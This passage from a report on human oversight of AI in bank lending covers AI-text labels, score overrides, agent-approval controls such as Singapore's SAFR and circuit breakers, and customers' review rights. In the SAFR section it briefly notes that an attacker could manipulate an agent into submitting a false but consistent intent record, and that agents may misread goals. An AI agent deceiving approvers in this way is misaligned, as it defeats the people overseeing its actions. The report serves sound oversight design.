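A repository like that could supply the model name and version for a label. But the practices Yeo describes govern models and a programming tool, not the information a credit analyst sees beside a number. There seems to be little public evidence of how named banks label AI text for their lending staff, so most of the evidence for choosing one label design over another has to come from experiments outside banking.

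### Source links, and what to keep visible

In one such experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered factual questions with help from an AI system. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table gives the share of cases in which people submitted the same answer as the AI.

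| What came with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone helped people in both situations. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, and when a wrong answer came with both sources and an explanation, the sources barely helped. An AI-written paragraph in a credit memo is itself a fluent explanation, so adding links to it may help less than a bank expects.

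People also clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of answer. Yet links can reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that the presence of citations significantly increased trust in a chatbot's answer. Credit analysts may open links more often than these participants, who were answering trivia chosen so that most people would not know the answer. Analysts know how to read a bank statement and have a professional duty to do so.

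The low click rate is a strong reason not to hide anything important behind a click. The state of the passage and its most relevant limit should always be visible, while the model version and edit history can wait until someone asks for them. Large items from the source could also appear beside the text. If "£24,000, 14 May, sale of van" had appeared next to the £96,000, Shah would probably have noticed it without opening anything.

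### A confidence number or words

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, mentions confidence scores as one way to design a system to counter automation bias. Evidence suggests that these scores affect people, though not always as intended.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment with loan applications. When the AI's confidence was high, the odds that participants relied on it were about 3.4 times the odds when its confidence was low, and participants reported less mental effort. This greater reliance is useful if the AI is more often right when its confidence is high, and harmful if it isn't. The participants had little experience of lending, so underwriters might react less strongly.

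Results from medicine were more mixed. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, a low confidence score significantly reduced trust compared with no score, while a high score made no significant difference. More detail about uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several levels of detail, and one of the more detailed displays raised people's confidence in the AI from 3.24 to 3.52 on a five-point scale and lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.28 to 4.09.

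These results don't settle whether bank staff do better with a number or with words. A reasonable rule is to show a number only when the bank has tested it against what happened. If a cash forecast comes with an 80% range, about 160 of the last 200 results should have fallen inside it. Written summaries can seldom be scored so simply. Beside the joinery paragraph, "Two receipts above £10,000 may not be sales" would be more useful to Shah than "87% confident", because it identifies the figure to doubt.

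Some evidence supports specific wording in labels. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people check AI answers and found that describing where a system tends to fail had improved checking in three kinds of task. They call the evidence promising but limited.

### One banner or labels by risk

A single banner saying that AI can make mistakes is the easiest label to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study they reviewed, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much the students followed its diagnostic advice.

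However, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that a fixed disclaimer significantly helped people rely on AI more appropriately when they answered questions from the American law school admission test. It reduced both excessive trust and excessive doubt. No other measure produced a significant improvement on this task, including more elaborate ones such as highlighting uncertain words. On a second task, which involved estimating numbers, no measure reliably worked. Checking a cash-flow summary involves both reasoning and numbers, so a disclaimer banner might help a little.

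There is only poor direct evidence that staff stop noticing a label that is always there, although the objection is common and plausible. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people by a school student, found signs of this for AI texts. A disclaimer at the top scored 3.11 out of 5 for influence, but texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12, so participants were probably not rating the disclaimer's influence. The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference. A bank that wants to know whether its analysts still notice a label after six months will have to test them itself.

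Grading labels by risk is a sensible precaution in the meantime. Wikimedia's *Machine assistance*, a software design guide, reserves detailed disclosure for output that is less predictable or higher-risk. In a bank, the tool could carry one unobtrusive banner, with a prominent mark only on unchecked figures that affect a decision. The mark would disappear once someone checked the figure, so staff would have a reason to look for the mark.

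### Text without a label

Labelling some passages changes how people read the rest, because items without a warning gain credibility when others carry one. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a related study of labels on images. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but people became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims that carried the label.

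Leaving text unlabelled does not always make people trust it more. In *Label Over Logic?*, comments with no source label received the lowest average rating, 2.71. But each participant was assigned one type of label, so nobody saw both labelled and unlabelled comments. Unlabelled text may gain credibility only when it appears alongside labelled text, as it always does in a partly labelled credit memo.

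ASCL, a British association of school and college leaders, deals with this by promising that any of its unlabelled content is free of AI. A bank would struggle to keep such a promise, since an analyst can paste in text from an outside chatbot. It could instead label every passage with its origin: "AI draft", "written by analyst", "from the accounts", or "source not recorded" for pasted text. It should also mark each passage "checked" or "not checked", whatever its origin. If Shah writes, without AI, that the joinery firm's owner expects two large contracts in the spring, that sentence could mislead the committee as badly as the van did, and someone should ask to see the contracts.

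## Building an override path for bank staff

Long before banks used AI, they had to decide when staff could disregard a credit score. Some of the most practical advice is in a 1997 American bulletin that is no longer in force.

### Advice from 1997

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) went to American national banks and the examiners who inspect them. Examiners had found some banks applying scores inconsistently and overriding them too often. The OCC accepted that overrides could be justified, but wanted each bank to write clear guidelines on overriding scores, "including who may do so and under what circumstances".

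It divided overrides into three kinds. A policy override follows a rule management has set for certain applications, such as a lower cut-off for long-standing customers. An informational override relies on something the model doesn't use, such as the nurse's permanent contract. An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling".

Overrides based on a hunch are the hardest to defend, and a bank can reasonably forbid them. If an American lender declines an applicant who passed, it has no specific reason to put in the adverse action notice. Approving an applicant who failed leaves a European lender without an assessment to support the loan.

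The OCC also distinguished high-side from low-side overrides. It wanted banks to set maximum override rates, track overrides by reason, and phase out those that did not prove effective. Some banks that refer a band of scores to an analyst left the whole band out of their override figures. The OCC objected to this and treated the top of the band as the cut-off.

Using that method, the nurse's bank, which has a cut-off of 600 and refers scores from 585 to 615, would count every approval in the band as a low-side override and miss the refusal of someone who scored 610. A bank with a real cut-off inside its band would do better to measure from that cut-off, as long as it leaves no one out.

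The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026 without replacing its advice on overrides. That advice therefore remains a useful starting point, but examiners will not hold banks to it.

### Overrides of internal ratings in the EU

European capital rules cover overrides because overrides affect the bank's own safety. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, and the amount depends on how risky the loans are. Some banks calculate that risk from their own ratings of borrowers. The largest banks need permission from the European Central Bank to do this, according to its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). If an analyst moves a borrower to a better grade, the bank may need less capital for the loan.

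The EBA quotes the main provision, Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which requires these banks to document when human judgement may override a rating's inputs or outputs and who approves the override. They must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings perform, including the results for each person who made overrides.

Under Article 173 of the same law, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), someone who does not directly benefit from the decision to lend must complete or approve ratings of companies, institutions and governments. A relationship manager whose bonus depends on new loans therefore can't give final approval to a client's rating.

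These provisions govern the rating and not the loan. A credit committee can accept a company's grade and still refuse to lend to it.

"Override" also has a wider meaning in the EBA guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) than in consumer lending. The guidelines list overrides of inputs separately from overrides of outputs. This distinction is useful for any lender, because an employee can get an applicant approved either by raising her income figure or by ignoring her score.

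### Correction, override or exception

Suppose a self-employed translator applies to the nurse's bank for a £10,000 loan over four years (the figures are invented). She pays herself £2,400 a month from a business account, after setting money aside for tax. In June she moved that account to another bank. Since then the payments have carried her own name, and the transaction model has treated them as transfers of her savings between accounts. It counts only six payments in the past twelve months, so it estimates her income at £1,200 a month.

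She therefore scores 591, below the cut-off. She also fails a policy rule that caps repayments at 40% of income, because hers would be £540 a month, or 45% of her estimated income.

An underwriter who wanted to approve her without changing the income would need two permissions. Approving her at 591 is a low-side override, a judgement that the score does not reflect everything relevant about her. Waiving the 40% limit is a policy exception, which means the bank accepts a loan outside its normal rules. That decision depends on how much risk the bank wants, so a manager should make it.

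Neither is necessary if the underwriter corrects the income to £2,400. Her repayments then take 22.5% of her income, and the model gives her a new score of 618. Staff should check the inputs before they consider an override, because an override would approve the loan but leave the wrong income in the bank's systems.

### From referral to corrected decision

The translator's case might go through these steps.

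1. The system refers her application because 591 is in the referral band. At 570 it would have refused her with no employee involved, so the bank needs a second trigger. It could refer anyone whose estimated income is less than 70% of the income they stated, and have the app ask for documents first, since some applicants exaggerate.
2. Reed, an underwriter, sees the evidence. The screen shows the stated and estimated incomes side by side, the payments that the model counted, and the largest ones it left out. Six payments of £2,400 labelled "own savings" stand out. Reed asks for her tax return and business account statements, which support her figure.
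3. Reed records a first view before the screen shows the score or the recommendation: "Income about £2,400. Affordable. Likely approve."
4. The screen then shows "591, decline". Reed can accept this, change it, or refer the case to someone with more authority or expertise. Reed enters the correct income, attaches the documents and runs the model again.
5. Reed picks "income misread" from a fixed list of reasons and adds a sentence: "Transfers since June are her earnings from the business."
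6. Malik, a second underwriter, compares the new income with the documents, because the correction moved her from a refusal to an approval.
7. The bank's software sends the corrected income to every system that used the old one.
8. The bank sends her an offer that gives the income it relied on, so that she can catch any new mistake.

Banks can easily neglect the seventh step. If the pricing model still uses the score of 591, the translator gets her loan at too high a rate. If the transaction model recalculates her income every month, it may replace Reed's figure with £1,200 again, and the bank may cut her card limit next year. The correction therefore needs an expiry date, and automatic updates should not overwrite it before then.

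Reed's reason code should also alert whoever is responsible for the transaction model. Other self-employed customers will have changed banks too, and the bank will have refused some of them automatically. The bank should search for refusals that fit the same pattern and reopen them.

### Whether staff should decide before they see the AI's answer

Recording Reed's first view gives the bank evidence, which it may need in Britain or Colorado, that Reed did more than confirm a recommendation. The system should lock the first view when the score appears, because an entry that staff can change later doesn't show what they thought before seeing the score.

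The method takes time, and Reed can guess from the referral itself that the score is near the cut-off. Reed's view is also less independent if it comes from an AI-written summary of the file, so the evidence screen should show source figures.

Having staff record their first view before they see the score doesn't suit every task. An analyst who receives a fraud alert needs to know immediately what triggered it, because a genuine customer may be waiting at a till. For loans, where a few minutes matter less, recording the first view beforehand seems the better default. It may or may not also make decisions more accurate.

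### How hard an override should be

If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a four-minute form, an underwriter with six minutes per case will override only when the error is glaring. A bank could make the two equally easy, but some extra effort may be justified to discourage excessive overrides, which the OCC worried would defeat the purpose of using a model. BankersOnline, a compliance site for American bankers, went further in an older article, arguing that if a scoring system works "there should be no need for overrides".

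That goes too far, because a model can work well on average and still lack a fact about one person. The extra effort should go into showing that fact. It was reasonable to require Reed to attach a tax return, but Reed should not also have had to write an essay or ask a manager who dislikes exceptions.

Requiring a reason for every decision would remove one incentive to agree with the model, but at 30 seconds per reason, an underwriter with 80 referrals a day would spend 40 minutes writing them. A sensible compromise is to require a reason for every refusal and every departure from the model, but not for an approval that the model also recommended. The bank needs reasons for refusals anyway, because it may have to give them to the customer.

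Staff will learn which override reason gets them to the next case fastest, so the list of reasons should be short and specific, without entries such as "professional judgement". The system should also prompt staff for the document that supports the reason they choose. The free-text field is for facts the list doesn't cover. If many underwriters type the same thing there, the bank should add it to the list.

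### Who may override, and in which direction

Banks often set staff authority limits by loan size. That works for low-side overrides, which approve applicants who fell short of the cutoff, because the bank can lose the money it lends. It works badly for high-side overrides, which deny a loan to an applicant who qualified but cost the bank little. A second person should therefore approve high-side overrides whatever the amount.

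The table gives an example for the translator's bank, with invented limits.

| Action | Who may take it | Second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input, with a document | Any underwriter | Second underwriter, if the correction changes the outcome |
| Approve up to 15 points below the cut-off | Underwriter up to £10,000; senior underwriter above that | Credit manager above £25,000 |
| Approve 16 to 40 points below | Senior underwriter | Credit manager, always |
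| Approve more than 40 points below | Nobody | Not available |
| Decline above the cut-off | Any underwriter | Second underwriter, always |
| Exceed the 40% repayment limit | Credit manager | Another credit manager above £25,000 |
| Waive a legal requirement, such as minimum age | Nobody | Not available |
| Switch off a model | Any credit manager or risk officer on duty | None to stop it; two people to restart it |

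Overrides are banned below 560 because the odds of repayment at that score are only 5 to 1, and the bank needs 20 to 1 to break even. An underwriter who is convinced that such an applicant will repay has probably found an error in the data, and should correct it and run the model again.

The second approver should look at the documents before reading the first underwriter's conclusion. Otherwise the approver will tend to accept that conclusion, just as underwriters tend to accept the AI's recommendation. A bank with a small team can limit the second check to overrides that would change the outcome, as in the table's rule for corrections.

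### Preventing favouritism

BankersOnline gave an example of how overrides can lead to discrimination. A loan officer knows, or feels he knows, a 37-year-old white man and approves him despite his score. BankersOnline asked whether the officer would do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score. He may not intend to treat her worse, and his written reason for approving the man may be true.

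The OCC told examiners to look for discrimination in overrides by comparing applicants with similar scores. They could compare applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from a protected group, to see whether the refused applicants were as well qualified. They could also start from high-side refusals, where a lender turns down someone whose score was good enough for approval. The OCC treated such differences as possible disparate treatment, meaning that a lender treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate treatment remains illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even though the bulletin is no longer in effect and the CFPB has removed the effects test.

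Frequent overrides can be fair. OCC official Wayne Rushton said in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that a bank trying to expand one area of lending could override scores as long as it did so "on a fair and equal basis".

Favouritism can also begin before an override. If Reed asks the translator for a tax return but lets the app refuse a minicab driver with the same gap in his income, the translator gets a chance that the driver doesn't. The OCC wanted banks to give all applicants similar assistance. A fixed rule for when to request documents does this better than letting underwriters decide who seems worth the effort.

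The bank can also assign referrals at random, hide names and photographs during the first review, and bar staff from cases that involve relatives, friends or their own commission. An address or a list of payments still reveals a good deal about a person, so the bank also has to compare how each underwriter treats similar applicants. European capital rules already require this kind of comparison for the performance of overridden ratings.

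### When the customer needs new reasons

The bank corrected its mistake before telling the translator anything, so it has no refusal to explain to her. Suppose instead that her new score had been 597 because of a missed payment. The bank would still refuse her, but "income too low" would now be a false reason. The letter has to give the reasons from the model's final run, so the software should not draft it until the decision is final.

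When staff decline an applicant who passed the scorecard, known as a high-side override, a person has to supply the reasons. If an applicant scores 630 and Reed declines him because his payslips look altered, the scorecard's reason codes can't explain the decline. The letter to the applicant has to include Reed's reason, in words that staff have checked against the rules on disclosing suspected fraud.

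A bank may also have to give reasons when it approves a loan. If an applicant asks for $10,000 and the bank offers $6,000, American law treats the offer as adverse action unless the applicant accepts it. The underwriter should record the reason for the lower amount while the file is still open, because a colleague who has to reconstruct it three weeks later may get it wrong.

### Approving what an AI agent does

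Reed could change the translator's result because nothing had happened yet. An AI agent may send money or alter an account itself, so the bank has to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board issued final guidance that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for that approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" because agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

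Banks have good reason not to copy the staff authority table for AI agents. An underwriter with a £10,000 limit would probably notice a request to pay the same loan twice, but an agent with that limit might make both payments because each is under £10,000.

Singapore has a detailed design for such triggers, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. The bank's software checks each action that an agent proposes before the action takes effect. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components:

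- a registry that confirms which agent is making the request
- a repository of the bank's rules, including legal requirements and the customer's instructions
- a "disposition engine" that compares the action with those rules and chooses an outcome
- a log of every decision, designed to reveal tampering.

The agent must submit a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The engine then denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it proceed under observation.

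*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that determine the outcome: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The example below, with invented limits, shows how a lender might apply them to a customer-service agent.

| Proposed action | Outcome | Main reason |
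|---|---|---|
| Refund a £12 late fee | Execute | Small and easy to reverse |
| Move a repayment date by ten days | Observe | Reversible, but could affect the credit file |
| Pay out £10,000 to an account added that morning | Escalate | Large, unusual and hard to reverse |
| Lower a customer's credit limit | Deny | Outside the agent's authority |

A limit on each action is not enough, because an agent that misunderstands its task could refund a thousand late fees in a minute. The bank also needs to limit the total per customer and per day, and the number of actions the agent can take in an hour.

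### What the approver sees

According to Boksic, the SAFR paper criticises current escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A better escalation request would show the action, the rule that triggered the request, the evidence, the time left, and what happens if nobody answers. If nobody answers a request about a payment to a new account, the bank should not send the money. Holding a payroll due at midnight could also cause harm, so the bank should have a second approver on call.

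The approver shouldn't have to trust the agent's own account. According to Boksic, the paper recognises that an attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but internally consistent envelope. Boksic's employer, Treblle, has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, but the problem is real. The amount and payee on the approver's screen should come from the payment system, and the customer's instruction from the original message.

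Bank staff cannot approve every action that AI agents propose. If agents propose 50,000 actions a day and the bank escalates 1% of them, staff get 500 requests. At four minutes each, those take 33 hours a day, which is more than four full-time employees can handle. Singh (2026), in *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, argues that an agent whose every action needs a human signature is "a very expensive keystroke assistant". This argument is strong for late fees but much weaker for refusing credit, where approval by a person gives the customer something that a faster process doesn't.

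Under data protection law, an automatic check also cannot substitute for a person. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agents that SAFR covers could be used to approve credit applications, for example. If such an agent refused a British applicant and the engine executed the refusal, the decision would still be solely automated, no matter how many rules the engine had checked.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS has not committed to making it mandatory. Singh still expects examiners to test banks against it. A bank in Singapore could reasonably use SAFR as a design and look to MAS's guidelines for what the regulator expects.

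### Pausing and reversing an agent

Approval in advance will not catch every bad action, so staff also need to be able to stop an agent. JPMorganChase listed circuit breakers and human override mechanisms among its controls in a response to the Financial Stability Board. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a preset limit. Singh describes one at the Singaporean bank DBS that withdraws a model from use when any of its live measurements passes its limit. Singh also cites a June 2026 review in which most of the American banks surveyed had no tested procedure for shutting down their generative AI.

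Stopping an AI agent should be easier than restarting it. If refunds suddenly triple, the employee who notices should be able to pause them without finding a manager, because an unnecessary ten-minute pause does little harm. The bank should be able to pause one kind of action, one agent or all of them, so that a problem with refunds doesn't also delay loans. It also has to decide what to do with queued actions. Holding them for a person to check is usually safest.

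Reversal is harder, because cancelling an instruction after the money has gone does not bring the money back. In its general framework for AI agents, IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, treats reversibility as one of the main factors in an agent's risk. A bank can apply this by writing down how it would undo each kind of action before it lets an agent take it. Undoing a refund requires a matching charge and a message to the customer. Undoing a wrong entry on a credit file requires a correction at the bureau and a check on whether another lender has already relied on the entry. If nobody can describe a reliable way to undo an action, the agent should not take it without a person's approval.

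## Handling a customer's request for human review

The app refused the electrician a £5,000 loan within a minute. No underwriter saw his application, so staff had no chance to override the decision, and he can only ask for a review afterwards. The refusal letter cited heavy card use and a missed payment to a mobile phone company in March. Suppose the phone company had billed him by mistake and has admitted this in a letter to him.

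### From the request to the reply

The electrician's refusal letter already offered him a review. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* mentions a weaker option, which is to consider stating the right to a review in the terms and conditions, where few customers would find it. In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law wanted a lender with two ways of reaching a customer, such as email and post, to use both, and to write in the language it normally uses with that customer.

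The electrician replies in the app on 4 December, "The phone bill was a mistake, I've got a letter." He shouldn't have to mention human review. Staff, and any chatbot that reads the message first, need to recognise it as a request for review, record the date and tell him when to expect an answer. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that set deadlines for this, though they are not yet final. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reported that a company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. In Britain the message may also count as a complaint, which normally gives the bank eight weeks to send a final response. It is safest to count both deadlines from the same day.

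The bank next checks who made the request. The August draft called for "reasonable means" of establishing that it came from the consumer or a legally authorised guardian. The electrician has logged in to the app, so the bank needs nothing more. If he had written from an unfamiliar email address, the bank would need to verify his identity, because its reply will contain details of his finances.

The bank then reviews the disputed fact. It can immediately accept the phone company's letter for its own decision, but it cannot change the bureau's file. According to the law firm Ogletree (2026), the August draft would have lenders pause the adverse outcome where possible while a correction is made. A pause would do little for someone already refused a loan, but it would help someone whose credit limit is about to fall.

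When the first decision was automated, the bank can't make the review independent in the usual way, by excluding the person who decided. Pressure on the reviewer is more likely to come from the team that owns the model, which may not welcome reversals, or from a sales manager who wants the loan approved. The bank should pick an underwriter who reports to neither.

Without the missed payment, the electrician scores 652, above the cut-off of 640. In most places the underwriter could enter the correction and run the model again. This may be a problem in Colorado, where AI "may not assist" in the review under the adopted rules, as quoted by Staney. Read literally, that rules out the quickest way to fix a data error. A lender could correct the data and rerun the model first, then start the human review only if the applicant still fails. This seems compatible with the rule's likely purpose of stopping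 one machine from confirming another, but the lender should still count the 45 days from the original request.

The reply might read:

> One of our lending staff reviewed your application on 9 December. You showed us that the missed payment in March was the phone company's mistake, so we no longer count it. We can offer you the £5,000 loan at the rate that applied on 2 December. The missed payment is still on your credit file, and other lenders will see it until the credit bureau corrects it.

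If the bank refuses the customer again, the letter should give the reviewer's own reasons, respond to the customer's evidence and explain where they can complain. In Britain, they have six months from the bank's final response to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and they can complain to the ICO about how the bank handled their data. In the UAE, the ombudsman is Sanadak.

A customer in Colorado has much less recourse. She cannot enforce the act herself, and Staney reports that a court order has put the attorney general's enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's case. So the right to a review may begin on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the adopted rules expressly count both activities as financial services, so the right will cover more than new loans.

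### What each regime requires of the reviewer

The UAE column follows Pinsent Masons' summary of the central bank's guidance. The Colorado column combines the statute with the adopted deadlines and, where marked, the August draft.

| | EU credit directive | UK Article 22C | Colorado | UAE guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Not stated | Not stated | Can approve, modify or override | Full authority to approve or reject where a person makes the decision |
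| Competence | Not stated | Not stated | Trained; knowledge of the subject to match the stakes (draft) | None mentioned |
| Information | Not stated | Not stated | Primary evidence; the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | None mentioned |
| Independence | Not stated | Not stated | Must not default to the output; separate from the first decision-maker where feasible, and shielded from managers' pressure (draft) | None mentioned |
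| Deadline | None | None of its own; data protection requests normally have a month | 45 days | None mentioned |

The directive's silence leaves room for a weak review, but a lender probably can't just accept the request and do nothing more. The directive gives consumers the right to "request and obtain" an explanation but only to "request" a review. However, the same paragraph begins with a right to "request and obtain" human intervention, and the review is part of that intervention. The reviewer also seems to need some authority to change the result, because an employee without it could hardly review "the decision on the granting of the credit".

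In the UK, the ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) treats human intervention, representations and contesting a decision as separate safeguards, and it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. Until that code is in place, a bank could apply the ICO's test for meaningful human involvement before a decision, which covers authority, discretion and training, to the people who review decisions afterwards, since it would be odd to accept a less capable person for correcting a decision than for making it.

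Pinsent Masons reports that the UAE guidance, though not binding, recognises customers' rights to request human review and correct inaccurate data. The guidance also limits AI without direct human involvement to "low-risk, non-material processes". An instant loan refusal does not fit that description well, so a bank following the guidance would involve a person earlier and might receive fewer requests for review.

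Colorado has the fullest standard for human review but also the widest exception, because lenders owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the availability of qualified reviewers among the August draft's factors for deciding what is reasonable. This could reward lenders for failing to train reviewers. The size of the harm and whether it can be undone are also factors, and they should carry more weight because lenders cannot manipulate them as easily.

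AFSA pointed out that human review requires trained reviewers, access to primary evidence and a tracking system, so it may be the hardest duty for lenders to prepare for in time. But Crenshaw suggested that if the state staged the deadlines, the highest-impact duties, such as human review, should come first.

### A reconsideration or a new decision

All four regimes let the customer have the decision reconsidered, but none entitles the customer to the loan, or even to a decision that ignores the first one. This limit matters most when the customer's circumstances have changed. Suppose the electrician had no letter from the phone company but paid off £1,500 of card debt on 5 December. The refusal on 2 December would still have been correct, and a reviewer who considered only that day's facts would uphold it, even though the electrician might now qualify.

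A sensible reviewer would ask whether the bank's original decision was right and whether the bank would lend today. If the bank made a mistake, the customer should get the terms they would have had originally, without a second credit search on their file. If the customer's finances have improved since then, they should get today's terms, and the letter should say that this is a new decision.

### A frozen account

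A frozen account can need a faster review than a refused loan, for which a customer can usually wait a week. Suppose a care worker sells her car for £4,200 and the buyer pays by transfer on a Friday afternoon. A fraud model flags the payment as unusual and freezes her account at 17:40. Her rent is due on Monday, so a review that takes a month would come too late.

The bank should therefore review automatic freezes without waiting for a request, and have someone on duty at weekends who can lift them. That person should be a fraud or financial crime investigator, because an underwriter would not know what to look for. The investigator should consider how much money needs to stay frozen. If only the £4,200 is suspicious and the law allows it, the bank may be able to hold that sum and let her pay the rent from the rest.

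Giving reasons is harder if the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering, because it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. It also might not be free to release the money. A British bank that asks the National Crime Agency for consent may wait seven working days for an answer, and if the agency refuses, the money is held for another 31 days.

The bank can still review the case even though it is banned from revealing the report. An investigator can ask where the payment came from, accept the receipt for the car and, if no legal hold applies, lift the freeze. If the freeze stays, the bank should use the same wording whether or not it has made a report, because a special letter for reported customers would reveal the report. For example, it could write: "A member of staff has reviewed the restriction and it remains in place. We cannot discuss the reasons. We will review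 it again by 6 p.m. on Sunday." This doesn't reveal whether the bank has made a report, and it gives the customer a time to plan around.

In Britain, a customer can demand human intervention if the decision to freeze her account was solely automated. Colorado's act excludes fraud prevention, and it doesn't require companies to make disclosures that would compromise their legally required fraud or money-laundering controls.

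The fraud exclusion covers only some decisions about checking accounts. The August draft counted checking accounts as a financial service and gave "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as a sample disclosure. A customer can ask for a review if the bank closes her account because a model predicts that she will be unprofitable, but not if it does so because a fraud model flagged her. If the bank gives no reason, she cannot tell which happened and so does not know whether she has the right to a review.

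An ombudsman can later decide that a freeze was unfair and award compensation. But the bank first has weeks to answer the complaint, so any decision will come too late for the care worker's rent payment.

### A score the reviewer cannot inspect

Suppose a bank automatically refuses anyone with a credit bureau score below 520, and a chef scores 471. The reviewer sees the score and perhaps a few reason codes, but not the calculation. One code points to a £310 default that belongs to the chef's former flatmate.

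The reviewer cannot test the score but can compare the bureau's file with the chef's documents, discount the default, and assess his income, spending and other debts without using the score. The review can lead to a loan only if the bank has authorised the reviewer to lend to someone who scores below 520.

Waiting for the bureau may take too long. An American bureau has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and up to 15 more if the consumer sends further information during those 30 days. If the chef lived in Colorado and opened his dispute on the day he requested the review, the bureau's answer might not arrive until day 45, the lender's deadline for finishing the review. The reviewer should decide based on the documents available and look again if the bureau later corrects the file.

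Colorado's right to correct data covers the default but not the score. It is uncertain whether banks must honor that right, though the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, interprets the act as requiring them to.

The reviewer should have more than a score to work from. A bureau that sells scores for lending decisions would probably count as a developer in Colorado and have to give the lender instructions for human review. The August draft added instructions, where appropriate, for working out the main factors behind a result. A developer could protect its trade secrets but would still have to give the lender enough information in another form.

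In the EU, the chef may also be able to ask the bureau for human intervention, because under the SCHUFA judgment the score itself can count as an automated decision. He has good reason to approach both companies, since the bank can give him the loan but only the bureau can stop the next lender from receiving the same score of 471.

### How many reviewers a bank needs

Suppose a lender automatically declines 200,000 applications a year, 2% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. That makes 4,000 reviews and 3,000 hours of work. If an employee has 1,500 hours a year for casework after holidays, training and meetings, the lender needs two full-time reviewers.

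| Share who ask | Reviews a year | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 750 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 5 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 15,000 | 10 |

Each percentage point adds one employee. Staffing also rises in proportion to the length of a review, so the 2% case would need four people if each review took 90 minutes.

Two reviewers at an assumed £40 an hour cost £120,000 a year, or £30 per review and 60p per declined application. A lender of this size would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable. A company making £200 loans could more easily argue that it is, because one review could use up its profit on the loan.

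The 2% is an assumption. The lender partly controls the real rate, since more people will probably request a review if the refusal notice has a button for it than if they have to write a letter. Article 18 of the credit directive does not require lenders to publish how many applicants request a review or how many decisions change. A new team can start with an assumed rate and replace it with its own count after a few months.

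A low request rate is not evidence that the refusals were sound. If about 6% of this lender's credit refusals were unjustified, as in the German estimate, it would wrongly refuse about 12,000 people a year. Even if all 4,000 requests came from them, about 8,000 mistakes would go unreviewed.

Annual averages also hide surges. Suppose a payroll company changes its payment references, causing the lender to wrongly refuse 3,000 people in a week, and 20% of them ask for a review. Those 600 requests need 450 hours, and the two reviewers are already fully occupied. Two borrowed underwriters working 30 hours a week each would need seven and a half weeks to finish the reviews, which is longer than Colorado's 45 days. The lender would do better to fix the fault and reassess all 3,000 applications, including those of the 2,400 people who didn't ask for a review.

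## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Reviewers reduce a lender's mistakes only if they fix more errors than they introduce. They may not, because people can accept a machine's wrong answers, overrule its right ones, or do both.

### Green's case against human oversight

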